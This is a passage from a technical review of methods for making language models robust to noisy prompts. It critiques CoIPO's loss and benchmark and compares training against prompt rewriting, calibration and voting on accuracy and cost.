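| Noisy prompt's probabilities | KL to clean | KL to other task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
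| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.64 | −0.57 |

The training is meant to move the noisy prompt from the first row to the second. Noise had lowered the model's confidence, and after this change it is nearly as high as with the clean prompt.

### Where the formula falls short of its aim

The last row of the table shows a problem. The loss is lower there than in the third row, where the noisy and clean outputs are identical. Writing out the two KL terms explains why, because the parts that contain log p_noisy cancel:

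L = Σ_i p_noisy,i × log(p_other,i / p_clean,i)

If the other two outputs stay fixed, the formula is a weighted average, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the token whose probability in the clean output is highest relative to its probability in the other output. Minimizing it therefore doesn't stop at matching the noisy prompt's output to the clean one, but pushes it further, towards complete certainty in that token. This doesn't reduce accuracy when the model answers the clean prompt correctly, but it also makes the model more confident in wrong answers.

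The loss also has no lower limit. If the noisy prompt gives the two labels probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and training lowers the first label's probability in the other task's output from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss drops from −0.26 to −3.48. At a probability of 0.0001, it is −7.39. Training could keep lowering the loss by distorting the answers to unrelated prompts, without making the noisy prompt's answer any more like the clean one's. DPO avoids this because its loss cannot fall below zero and flattens as the gap between the two answers grows.

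The formula also doesn't reward the correct answer. For a one-token answer such as "no", the model produces the relevant row before the answer enters its input, so the loss would be the same if the answer in the training data were "yes". Training could also lower the loss by moving the clean output towards the noisy one. In the example, if the clean prompt's probabilities became 0.60 and 0.40, the loss would drop from 0.29 to −0.02, but the model would be less certain on the clean prompt and no better on the noisy one.

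A cross-entropy term, which rewards the correct answer, would limit most of these problems, and CoIPO's actual training probably includes one. The settings listed for its experiments include a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000, which makes sense only if the loss has a second term. The ratio and the listed temperature of 0.05 are also the same as CoIN's, and CoIN's loss includes a cross-entropy term. However, the list covers all the experiments, so both settings could belong to the CoIN baseline alone.

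The results also suggest that CoIPO used the correct answers in training. It raised one model's accuracy on clean prompts by 12 points, which would be surprising otherwise.

### The argument from mutual information

Yang and colleagues also justify the loss with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a prompt X and an answer Y, it is:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

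H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is log 2, or 0.69. If each prompt makes one label 60% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.67 and the mutual information is 0.02. If each prompt makes one label 90% likely, the mutual information rises to 0.37. These two mutual information values equal the KL divergences from the other task in the first and third rows of the table, because the output for the other task's prompt was an even split. In this simple case, subtracting the second term is the same as rewarding the model for getting more information from the noisy prompt.

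But the argument doesn't show that the answers become more accurate. Its empirical version of mutual information is calculated from the model's own output probabilities, so it measures how strongly the answers depend on the prompt. A sentiment classifier that always called positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive would have the highest possible mutual information, 0.69, and an accuracy of zero.

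*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to the same conference, argues that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that needs more compute, both maximise mutual information and amount to a kind of contrastive learning. This makes it more natural to combine preference optimisation with contrastive learning, as CoIPO does, but the submission is about preferences between answers, not between prompts.

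### NoisyPromptBench

To test CoIPO, Yang and colleagues built NoisyPromptBench from the older PromptBench. It has five datasets:

- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same.
- QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same.
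- SST-2 asks whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative.

Each dataset has eight clean templates. Some state the question directly, and others give the model a role, such as "As a sentiment classifier". All 40 templates call for only the label. For example, one for SST-2 ends with "Answer with exactly 'positive' or 'negative'". The benchmark then adds noise by making several random changes to each template. The settings list 300 test items, and the published scores are consistent with using 300 items in each of the eight templates, or 2,400 answers per dataset and kind of noise.

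Every template requires an answer that is only a label, so the benchmark measures how well a model follows the format as well as how well it understands the task. An untrained Llama model scored 29.9% on QQP with clean prompts and 13.2% with replaced words. Choosing between the two labels at random would give about 50%, so the model must often have written something other than a label. Fine-tuning of any kind may raise such scores largely by teaching the model to reply with a label. The published tables give only accuracy, so readers can't tell wrong labels from replies that weren't labels.

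The "clean" prompts for QNLI, one of the five datasets, contain an error. The templates give the answer choices as "entailment" and "not_equivalent", but the second label belongs to the tasks about equivalent sentences and should be "not_entailment" here. The scoring program probably accepts the wrong label, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% without any training. The two answers are about equally common in QNLI, so a model that followed the template would score only about 50% if the program did not accept "not_equivalent".

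The benchmark also uses the same kinds of noise as the training data. StressTest inserts phrases from a short list that includes "and 1+1=2", which also appears in the training example about hair. A model could learn to ignore that phrase without learning to ignore irrelevant text in general. CheckList's random strings are new each time, but they always have ten letters and digits. Training on three kinds of noise and testing on the fourth would show how much of the benefit carries over to a new kind of noise.

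At least one of the tasks is also familiar, since the hair example comes from QQP. Yan and colleagues state that CoIN's training data covered the tasks in GLUE, which includes all five of these datasets. If CoIPO's data has the same mixture, the benchmark tests new templates for known tasks. As the previous section showed, training on varied prompts already worked well for new templates of known tasks, but much less well for unseen tasks.

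### Accuracy on clean and noisy prompts

The comparison includes four versions of each model. The base version has no extra training. The SFT version trains on noisy prompts with their correct answers, so its exposure to noise is not what separates it from CoIPO. The other two use CoIN and CoIPO. (None of the main tables includes a method that rewrites the prompt. An appendix compares CoIPO with two such methods, which the next section covers.)

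"Llama" here is a 7-billion-parameter model, apparently from the first Llama generation of 2023. The noisy column is the average over the four kinds of noise, and the last column is the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Overall average (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Base | 55.10 | 44.52 | 46.64 | 10.58 |
| Llama | SFT | 57.28 | 54.08 | 54.72 | 3.20 |
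| Llama | CoIN | 61.87 | 57.79 | 58.60 | 4.08 |
| Llama | CoIPO | 67.00 | 63.12 | 63.90 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 75.25 | 71.49 | 72.24 | 3.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 77.94 | 76.58 | 76.85 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoIN | 82.93 | 81.12 | 81.48 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoIPO | 83.88 | 83.34 | 83.45 | 0.54 |

Yang and colleagues base their headline comparisons on the overall averages, which include the clean prompts. CoIPO has the highest average on both models. It beats SFT by 9.2 points on Llama and 6.6 on Qwen, and CoIN by 5.3 and 2.0 respectively.

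A model can score well on noisy prompts because it scores well in general or because noise lowers its score only a little. On Llama, CoIPO leads SFT by 9.7 points with clean prompts and 9.0 with noisy ones, so none of its advantage comes from better resistance to noise. On Qwen, the lead grows from 5.9 points with clean prompts to 6.8 with noisy ones, so about 0.9 points of it come from better resistance to noise.

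Compared with the untrained model, SFT raised Llama's accuracy by 2 points on clean prompts and almost 10 on noisy ones, cutting the drop between them from 10.6 points to 3.2. So training on noisy examples with correct answers was enough to remove most of the sensitivity. CoIPO's extra loss mainly made the model better at the tasks, or at answering in the required form.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT has the smaller drop on Llama, but argue that it is less robust overall because its accuracy is so much lower. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, since CoIPO scores 63% on noisy prompts and SFT scores 54%. But the higher accuracy is weak evidence that CoIPO protects a model against noise, because the performance drop rate, which allows for different starting points, is 5.8% for CoIPO and 5.6% for SFT.

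### Results on individual datasets

More than half of CoIPO's lead over SFT on Llama comes from MRPC. SFT lowered Llama's accuracy on clean MRPC prompts from 62.0% to 41.0%, while CoIPO raised it to 64.5%. CoIPO's average lead is 9.2 points across all five datasets, but 5.5 without MRPC. Even 64.5% is slightly worse than a program would score by always answering "equivalent", because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are equivalent.

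It isn't clear why SFT did so badly there. The answer labels could be a cause: in the training example from QQP the answer options are "yes" and "no", while the benchmark uses "equivalent" and "not_equivalent", so a model that had learned to answer "yes" would fail the benchmark's format. But QQP itself has the same mismatch in the benchmark, and SFT nearly doubled the base model's score on it.

QQP is also where CoIPO coped worst with noise. These are Llama's scores on that dataset:

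| Method | Clean (%) | Misspelt (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.9 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 51.0 | 7.6 |
| CoIN | 50.7 | 39.5 | 11.2 |
| CoIPO | 66.0 | 48.5 | 17.5 |

CoIPO lost more accuracy than any other version, including the untrained model, and ended up below SFT. The comparison with the untrained model is slightly unfair, because a model that scores 30% has less accuracy to lose, but the comparison with SFT is fair. On MRPC, by contrast, misspellings lowered CoIPO's accuracy by only 3 points.

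On Qwen, by contrast, CoIPO's overall lead of two points comes mostly from QQP, where it averages 83.6% and CoIN averages 75.9%. The two methods are close on four datasets, and CoIN is about a point ahead on both MNLI and SST-2.

Qwen trained with CoIPO scored highest on prompts with random strings and lowest on prompts with replaced words. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can ignore unrelated text but struggle when key terms change. On Llama, however, misspellings lowered CoIPO's score more than replaced words did. Some replacements also remove information needed to understand the request, as in the "ses typist" example, and training should not be expected to recover it.

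### Counting edits

Yang and colleagues also measure how many edits a model can withstand. If r is the number of character edits and Acc(r) the accuracy after that many, the decoding radius for a chosen accuracy a is the largest r for which accuracy is still at least a:

R(a) = sup { r : Acc(r) ≥ a }

On MNLI, CoIPO had a clearly larger decoding radius than the base model. This measure again depends on both a model's starting accuracy and how much accuracy falls with noise. If two models each lose one point per edit, but one starts at 62% and the other at 55%, the first stays at or above 50% for 12 edits and the second for 5, although noise affects them equally. The chart also leaves out SFT, which would be a more informative comparison than the base model.

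Another experiment used random prompts with different amounts of noise. Models trained with CoIPO mostly lost between 0% and 20% of their accuracy, while the base models typically lost between 80% and 100%. Those prompts must have been far noisier than the ones in the benchmark, or the loss must have been calculated differently, because the base models lost an average of only 19% (Llama) and 5% (Qwen) in the main test.

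### Which part of the method helps

The ablation study uses four versions to test parts of the method separately. "Inverse DPO only" uses the difference between the noisy and clean outputs, apparently without the prompt from another task. "Contrastive only" works on hidden states, as CoIN does.

| Version | Llama average (%) | Llama drop | Qwen average (%) | Qwen drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.72 | 3.20 | 76.85 | 1.36 |
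| Contrastive only | 58.60 | 4.08 | 81.48 | 1.81 |
| Inverse DPO only | 62.72 | 3.97 | 82.86 | 0.56 |
| CoIPO | 63.90 | 3.88 | 83.45 | 0.54 |

The SFT and contrastive rows repeat the SFT and CoIN results from the main comparison, so only the version with inverse DPO alone is new. That version achieves nearly all of CoIPO's gain over SFT. It beats SFT by 8.0 points on Llama and 6.0 on Qwen, and the full method adds another 1.2 and 0.6. For misspellings on Llama and replaced words on Qwen, inverse DPO alone scored slightly higher than CoIPO.

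This fits Yan and colleagues' experience with CoIN, where prompts from other tasks also helped little. A simpler method that leaves out the subtracted term may be better, since that term has no lower limit and adds about a point at most. The method would then penalize only the difference between two outputs, with no third prompt. This is close to the consistency training in PPCL, so a direct comparison with PPCL would have been useful.

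The settings list only one random seed, so each result seems to come from a single training run. Differences of about a point between versions of CoIPO could easily be due to chance, since some scores in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison changed by several points between two versions of that work.

### Larger models

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger Qwen2.5 models. Each cell shows the overall average accuracy, followed by the accuracy drop.

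| Parameters | Base | SFT | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.2 / 3.8 | 76.9 / 1.4 | 81.5 / 1.8 | 83.5 / 0.5 |
| 14 billion | 77.5 / 3.2 | 79.8 / 0.5 | 71.9 / 3.8 | 83.9 / 1.3 |
| 72 billion | 80.4 / 4.7 | 84.0 / 0.2 | 81.7 / 1.3 | 85.0 / 0.6 |

CoIPO has the highest average at every size, but its lead over SFT shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.1 and then to 1.0. With 300 items per dataset, a difference of one point is hard to distinguish from chance.

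At 14 and 72 billion parameters, as on Llama, noisy prompts lower accuracy less after SFT than after CoIPO. The clearest case is the 72-billion-parameter model, where SFT kept accuracy on clean prompts at 84.2% and almost eliminated the drop, which had been 4.7 points. Misspellings had lowered the model's score to 71.9% before SFT, but afterward it scored 84.2% with misspellings too. SFT therefore left little sensitivity for a more elaborate loss to remove.

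CoIPO may still help large models despite this trend. The 72B model already scored 84% on clean prompts without CoIPO training, so these tasks left little room for improvement, and a harder benchmark might show larger differences. But the trend gives no reason to expect a large advantage in the much stronger models of 2026, and no published test has applied CoIPO to any of them.

CoIN's results are harder to explain. It improved the 7B model by 9 points but left the 14B model almost 6 points worse than it was without training. The same settings may not have suited the larger model. If so, CoIPO's 12-point lead over CoIN at that size is weak evidence that CoIPO is the better method.

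CoIPO doesn't seem to slow down training. Yang and colleagues report about 62 seconds per training step for each of SFT, CoIN and CoIPO. Performance rose steadily as they increased the training data from a sixteenth of the set to the full set, with smaller gains towards the end.

### Mathematics, code and open questions

Training on short labels could make a model worse at other tasks. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the base and CoIPO versions on GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short Python programs) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The TruthfulQA score in the table is based on whether an answer shares more wording with true reference answers than with false ones, as measured by BLEU.

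| Model | GSM8K (%), base → CoIPO | MBPP (%), base → CoIPO | TruthfulQA (%), base → CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 7.2 → 6.3 | 18.0 → 17.8 | 34.1 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 74.4 | 35.6 → 32.8 | 46.8 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.7 → 84.8 | 36.4 → 43.2 | 53.4 → 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.0 → 86.3 | 74.2 → 77.0 | 50.2 → 50.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that CoIPO does not reduce performance on these tasks and improves it slightly overall. This holds mainly for mathematics, where all three Qwen models gained. The other results are mixed. The 7B Qwen model lost almost 3 points on programming while the two larger ones gained, and most of the other TruthfulQA scores for the Qwen models fell a little.

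The gains in mathematics are too large to be chance, but they may be unrelated to noise in the prompts. A GSM8K answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model that has learned to put its answer in the right format more often would score higher without calculating any better. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning might have had the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include it.

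All of these prompts were also clean, so the results show that CoIPO did little damage to other abilities, but not that training on noisy requests for one-word labels helps a model handle a typo in a word problem or a programming task. CoIPO's training pairs use short fixed labels, so the model also gets no practice at recovering from an early mistake in a long answer.

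## Training and rewriting compared

The argument for training a model instead of rewriting its prompts has four premises:

- Rewriting costs something on every request, while training happens once.
- Rewriting adds errors of its own.
- Training makes the model robust to noise.
- Training doesn't harm the model's other abilities.

In presenting CoIPO, Yang and colleagues object to the cost and errors of rewriting, and offer their experiments as evidence that training works and does no harm. But the main gains they report are over SFT and CoIN, and rewriting appears only in an appendix.

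### The cost of each request

Rewriting user messages is costly, but a developer needs to correct a template only once, for a fraction of a cent.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to other methods used when the model answers. Ensembling, for example, runs the model on several versions of a prompt and combines the answers, so five versions take about five times as much computation as one.

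Worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) also add to the cost of every request. Four examples totalling 400 tokens would add $0.80 per 1,000 requests at the invented price of $2 per million tokens used earlier. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four-example prompts with training. On Llama3.2-1B, the examples raised the average ROUGE-L score from 0.051 to 0.192, while ordinary SFT raised it to 0.479. On Qwen3-8B, a much stronger base model, the score was 0.660 with examples, higher than with ordinary SFT (0.634) but lower than with the best training on several templates (0.673). Examples are a reasonable substitute for training only when the model is already good at following prompts.

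A developer who trains a model has to train again when moving to a new base model, and hosting a custom model can cost more than using a shared one.

### A direct test on perturbed instructions

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting with training on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Google's much smaller Flan-T5 Large. They used three classification tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

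Each task had six instructions, three that stated the task directly and three that gave the model a role, such as "a grammar check tool". DeepWordBug then searched for the misspellings that lowered accuracy most, and TextFooler did the same with word substitutions. Both left the data unchanged, along with the labels and function words in the instructions.

The comparison covered these methods:

- In self-denoising, the answering model first restores the instruction. Its prompt includes three pairs of altered and original instructions and a list of words it must not change. In the repeated version, the model corrects its own output until nothing changes, up to five times.
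- The fine-tuned denoiser works like repeated self-denoising, but a model trained with LoRA on 2,882 pairs of altered and clean texts does the correcting.
- Representation alignment trains the answering model on the same pairs with the same settings. It brings the hidden states for an altered text closer to those for the clean text, at one layer.
- In instruction ensembling, the model writes five corrected versions of the instruction, answers with each and takes a majority vote.
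- Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with others that make the instruction less surprising to a small language model.

The table shows the performance drop rate (PDR) with each method. The improvement is the share of the untreated models' PDR that a method removes, averaged over both kinds of noise.

| Method | PDR, misspelt (%) | PDR, words replaced (%) | Average improvement (%) | Accuracy on clean instructions (%) |
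|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 | | 80.1 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 | −16.3 | 79.3 |
| Instruction ensembling | 3.7 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 79.8 |
| Self-denoising | 1.6 | 13.0 | 41.7 | 80.0 |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5 | 12.5 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned denoiser, repeated | 3.0 | 7.2 | 59.2 | 79.1 |

Rewriting did better than training, but the gap in accuracy is smaller than the gap in the improvement column. Applying the average PDRs to the average clean accuracies gives a rough accuracy on noisy instructions of 70% with no remedy, 73.2% with alignment, 74.2% with self-denoising and 75.1% with the fine-tuned denoiser. Plain self-denoising therefore leads alignment by about one point, mostly because of Flan-T5, where self-denoising had a PDR of 2.5% and alignment 4.1%. On Llama 3 the two were almost level, at 12.2%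 and 12.5%.

The best method depends on the noise. For misspellings, a denoiser with no extra training removed about four fifths of the loss, and fine-tuning it made the results worse. For replaced words, alignment beat untuned self-denoising. This is probably because a misspelling usually has one obvious correction, whereas a denoiser has to guess which word a replacement displaced. Alignment only has to move the hidden states in the right direction, so it can work without recovering the exact word.

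Repeating the correction lowered the average PDR only from 7.3% to 7.0%, or about a quarter of a point of accuracy. It also needs at least a second call to check that nothing changes.

### Errors from rewriting and errors from training

Agrawal and colleagues also measured accuracy on clean prompts, which Mu and colleagues' tests did not include. Self-denoising lowered it by only 0.1 points, so rewriting did add errors in this setting, but they hardly mattered.

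The setting was easy, however, because there were only 18 clean instructions, all in ordinary English, and the denoiser had a list of words to leave alone. User messages contain names, code and quotations, but they don't come with such a list. In Sarkar and colleagues' sample of real prompts, 5% of rewrites kept none of the user's intent.

How well rewriting works depends heavily on the method. Perplexity smoothing, one of the two less successful rewriters, masks up to ten important words and fills each gap with a likely word. Many of the instructions have fewer than ten such words, so the method can replace nearly everything except the labels. A likely word may not be the one the developer wrote, which is probably why smoothing did more harm than the noise alone.

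The fine-tuned denoiser had the best results on noisy instructions but lost a full point on clean ones. Compared with the untuned repeated version, it gains about 0.7 points when the instruction is noisy and loses 0.9 when it is clean. By these figures, it is the better choice only if more than half of all instructions are noisy. (Its PDR also looks slightly better than it should, because PDR measures the loss from the method's own, lower clean accuracy.)

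Training can introduce errors as well. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SFT lowered Llama's accuracy on clean MRPC prompts by 21 points, and CoIN made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model worse. Developers can read a rewritten prompt to see what went wrong, but they can detect a bad update to a model's parameters only if their tests cover the affected task.

### Why the direct test doesn't settle the question

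The experiment used fixed instructions, where rewriting has its biggest advantages because the denoiser can run once per instruction and its errors can be corrected before the instruction is reused. With noisy user messages, the denoiser would have to run on every request, and its input would also include the data.

Both models were also small, and the noise came from a search for the most harmful changes. A larger model might be better at removing noise, but noise would also harm its answers less.

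The direct test used a simple training method too. Alignment adjusts hidden states and never uses the correct answer to a task. CoIN also adjusts hidden states, and it rarely beat plain training on varied templates in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison. The direct test left out the obvious alternative, SFT on noisy prompts with correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this kind of SFT cut Llama's PDR on misspelt and replaced words from 26% to 6%, a reduction of 78%. No method in the direct test achieved as large a reduction, but the results aren't comparable because Yang and colleagues used random noise and trained on the same kinds of noise that they tested.

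The most successful rewriter was itself a trained model. The fine-tuned denoiser and the aligned model learned from the same pairs with the same settings, and the denoiser did better (59.2% against 33.8%). For these tasks, it was better to train a model to repair flawed instructions than to train one to tolerate them. This is evidence against one form of training the answering model, but hardly against training in general.

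### Training on varied formats

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared training with several methods applied when the model answers. They studied only changes in formatting, such as "Question:" in place of "QUESTION-", and did not test rewriting. The main experiments used eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst results across ten formats.

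The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples in the same format as the question. The training method was LoRA on examples in many formats. Of the other methods, template ensembles average the model's probabilities over five formats, and batch calibration corrects the model's general preference for some answers. If a batch contains B questions, the calibrated score of answer y for question x is:

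score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ_i log p(y | x_i)

In an invented example, a prompt format might bias a model towards "yes", with average log-probabilities of −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". On one question the log-probabilities are −0.5 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no", so the model would answer "yes". Calibration subtracts the averages, which gives −0.1 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so the answer becomes "no".

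| Method | Accuracy compared with the baseline | Models with a significantly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | higher on all 8 models | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | lower | 4 of 8 |
| LoRA with varied formats | much higher | 1 of 8 |

Training made the models much better at the tasks but rarely made them less sensitive to format, and on one model the spread grew. Adding PPCL's consistency penalty led to a larger spread and lower accuracy than LoRA alone on every model. Sadrieh and Štefánik later also found poor results for PPCL.

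These results seem to contradict the large effect of SFT in Yang and colleagues' tests. The baselines may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues started from models that often failed to reply with a label, and SFT probably fixed this. Seleznyov and colleagues' baseline already showed the model two correctly formatted answers, so part of the problem was gone before training. The measures also differ: the spread compares two extremes, while the accuracy drop is an average.

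Batch calibration needs no training data and adds almost no computation, but it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", the model's preference for "yes" is justified, and removing it creates errors. When Seleznyov and colleagues made the answers in their test sets similarly unbalanced, calibration dropped from second to third place among the five methods, while LoRA stayed first. Calibration also works only when the answer comes from a fixed list.

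Zhou and colleagues build a similar correction into the model. Noise can shift a logit in one direction on average, so they subtract a constant from that logit to cancel the shift. They can find the constant without knowing the correct answers. If typos raise the logit for "positive" by 0.3 on every review, subtracting 0.3 cancels the effect. But if typos push good reviews towards "negative" and bad ones towards "positive", no single constant can correct both. Zhou and colleagues observed both kinds of shift, so this simple form of training can fix only some of the damage.

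### Larger models and majority votes

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two large models from 2024 and 2025, on ten of the tasks. For these models, they took a majority vote among the answers to different formats instead of averaging probabilities.

| Model | Spread with worked examples (points) | Spread with majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | |
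| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The large models were far less sensitive, even without special robustness training, though the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on a few tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases and left accuracy practically unchanged. Averaging probabilities had lowered accuracy in the small models because one bad format can distort an average but counts as only one vote.

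These results weaken the case for both remedies in strong models, because those models have little sensitivity left to remove. However, the results come from short answers. Seleznyov and colleagues' conference poster adds a test on school mathematics problems with long written solutions, where the effect of format depended on the model and on how it picked its tokens. One way of picking tokens could be twice as sensitive to format as the other.

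A developer who controls the prompt's format can also avoid most of this problem by choosing one good format and keeping it. Training on many formats helps mainly when the developer can't control the format, for instance when users paste in their own questions.

### How far the benefit of training reaches

Training thus makes the model robust to some kinds of noise and on some tests. This robustness is least reliable when the task or the data changes. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests on unseen tasks, the gap between the best and worst templates was still at least 40% of the average score after every training method.

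Seleznyov and colleagues trained some models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from a different collection than the test tasks. Those models did worse on the test tasks than models without this training that were given two worked examples. New combinations of familiar format elements did not cause a similar drop, so the change of data mattered more than the change of format.

*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) varied the share of perturbed instructions in the training data and tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on three general benchmarks. Training on noisy data often made the models more robust, though in some settings the model trained on clean instructions did slightly better.

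Most of these tests use short answers, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained models to write stable summaries. They argue that two summaries can be similar overall and still differ in one important name or conclusion. Their method therefore splits the summaries of a clean text and its noisy version into segments, matches them, and penalises the pairs whose meaning differs most. They report that models trained this way are more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases than models trained by comparing whole answers, and that the gains transfer better to other datasets. This suggests that training can also help with answers longer than one-word labels, but it has to suit the kind of answer.

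### Side effects of training

Several results support the premise that training leaves other abilities intact. CoIPO mostly preserved or improved scores in mathematics, but its results in programming were mixed. Alignment lowered the scores of Agrawal and colleagues' models by only 0.3 points on clean instructions. Li and colleagues describe their models' performance on clean text as "competitive", which could still mean a small loss.

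*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* even found gains from noisy training data. On MMLU with clean instructions, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored highest (66.0% and 78.6%) when all their training instructions were noisy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.6% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when three quarters of the instructions were noisy. These results come from the best of several mixtures of clean and noisy data, so some of the gain may be luck. Still, they make serious damage from noisy training data unlikely.

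General benchmarks can miss a more specific kind of harm. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) suggest that rigidly enforcing consistency could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs. They offer no data, but the concern is reasonable. For example, deleting "not" from an instruction is a small edit that reverses its meaning, and a model that has learned to ignore small edits might answer as if "not" were still there.

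Training on appended phrases carries a similar risk. StressTest phrases can be instructions, such as "just reply OK", but the correct answer in training is always the original label. A model that learns to ignore such phrases could also ignore a real instruction that a user adds at the end of a prompt. Detecting this would require pairs of prompts that differ by one word and have different correct answers. CoIPO's tests on mathematics, programming and noisy instructions were not designed to do this.

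A rewriter can make the same mistake by adding a word the user left out on purpose. But a developer can turn the rewriter off for requests where this matters, while the effects of training apply to every request.

### When training becomes cheaper

Training pays for itself once it has saved as much on rewriting as it cost. If F is the cost of preparing the training data, C the cost of each round of training and testing, K the number of rounds, r the cost of rewriting one request and s the extra cost of serving one request with a custom model, the break-even number of requests is:

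N = (F + K × C) / (r − s)

If s is as large as r, training never becomes cheaper.

The net cost r is about $0.62 per 1,000 requests, based on Mu and colleagues' token counts and the invented prices used earlier. Seleznyov and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters, and each run took between 1 and 24 hours on one NVIDIA A100, a processor widely used for AI. The remaining figures are invented: $2 per processor hour, $4,000 for preparing data, $1,000 for testing each trained model, and no extra cost for serving it.

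| What the training cost includes | Cost | Break-even (requests) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor hour | $2 | 3,200 |
| 24 processor hours | $48 | 77,000 |
| 24 processor hours, data and testing | $5,048 | 8.1 million |
| The same, and three retrainings for new base models | $8,192 | 13.2 million |

For a small model, the cost of people's work determines whether training is cheaper than rewriting the prompt, and processor time hardly matters. If the three retrainings happen within two years, training is cheaper only for an application with more than about 18,000 requests a day. Retraining costs less than the first training because the developer can reuse the data, but each new model still needs testing.

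The break-even point depends on how often the rewriter runs. With the safeguard described earlier, a check sends 80% of noisy prompts and 10% of clean ones to the rewriter. If a fifth of prompts are noisy, the rewriter handles only 24% of requests. Ignoring the cost of the check, this raises the break-even point from 13.2 million to 55 million requests. A fixed template needs rewriting only once, so training saves no recurring cost and can't be cheaper.

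The calculation assumes that both remedies lead to equally good answers, but a small difference in accuracy can matter more than the price. If a wrong answer costs the developer ten cents, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 per 1,000 requests, more than the $0.62 that rewriting costs. The formula also leaves out delay. A trained model answers immediately, which may be worth paying for when a person is waiting.

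### Who can use which remedy

Often the developer has no choice, because the remedies require different kinds of access to the model.

| Remedy | Access required | Added to each request |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting user messages | text only | usually one more model call |
| Correcting a fixed template | text only | nothing |
| Worked examples | text only | a longer prompt |
| Majority vote | text only | several more answers |
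| Batch calibration | probabilities of the possible answers | almost nothing |
| SFT on noisy prompts | weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | nothing, unless serving costs more |
| CoIPO, CoIN, PPCL or alignment | weights | nothing, unless serving costs more |

Companies that sell closed models keep the weights (the model's parameters) private. Some offer fine-tuning as a service, but Seleznyov and colleagues point out that customers usually cannot control the exact method. This lack of control matters less for SFT, which needs only prompts with correct answers. CoIPO and the other methods with special loss terms need outputs or hidden states that such a service may not expose.

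Rewriting works with any model that accepts text, and a person using a chatbot can ask it to correct a draft prompt. A company that trains its own models can instead add noisy prompts to training it would do anyway and spread the cost over every customer's requests, so the break-even point hardly matters to it.

A developer who can't train a closed model can still train a separate model to rewrite its prompts. Agrawal and colleagues' fine-tuned denoiser produces ordinary text, so a small open model of this kind could correct instructions for a large closed one. They didn't test such a pairing, and the denoiser's loss of accuracy on clean instructions is a reason to check it carefully before using it.

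A developer with access to the weights can train the answering model and also keep a rewriter, but the rewriter then helps much less. After SFT, the largest Qwen model that Yang and colleagues tested lost only 0.2 points to noise. Under the other assumptions from the earlier example (a fifth of prompts are noisy, the rewriter repairs 80% of them, and accuracy on damaged prompts is 40%), a rewriter would help that model only if it damaged fewer than one clean prompt in a thousand. It makes more sense to correct the fixed template once, train the model on noisy user messages, and rewrite only the messages that a check flags as badly garbled.
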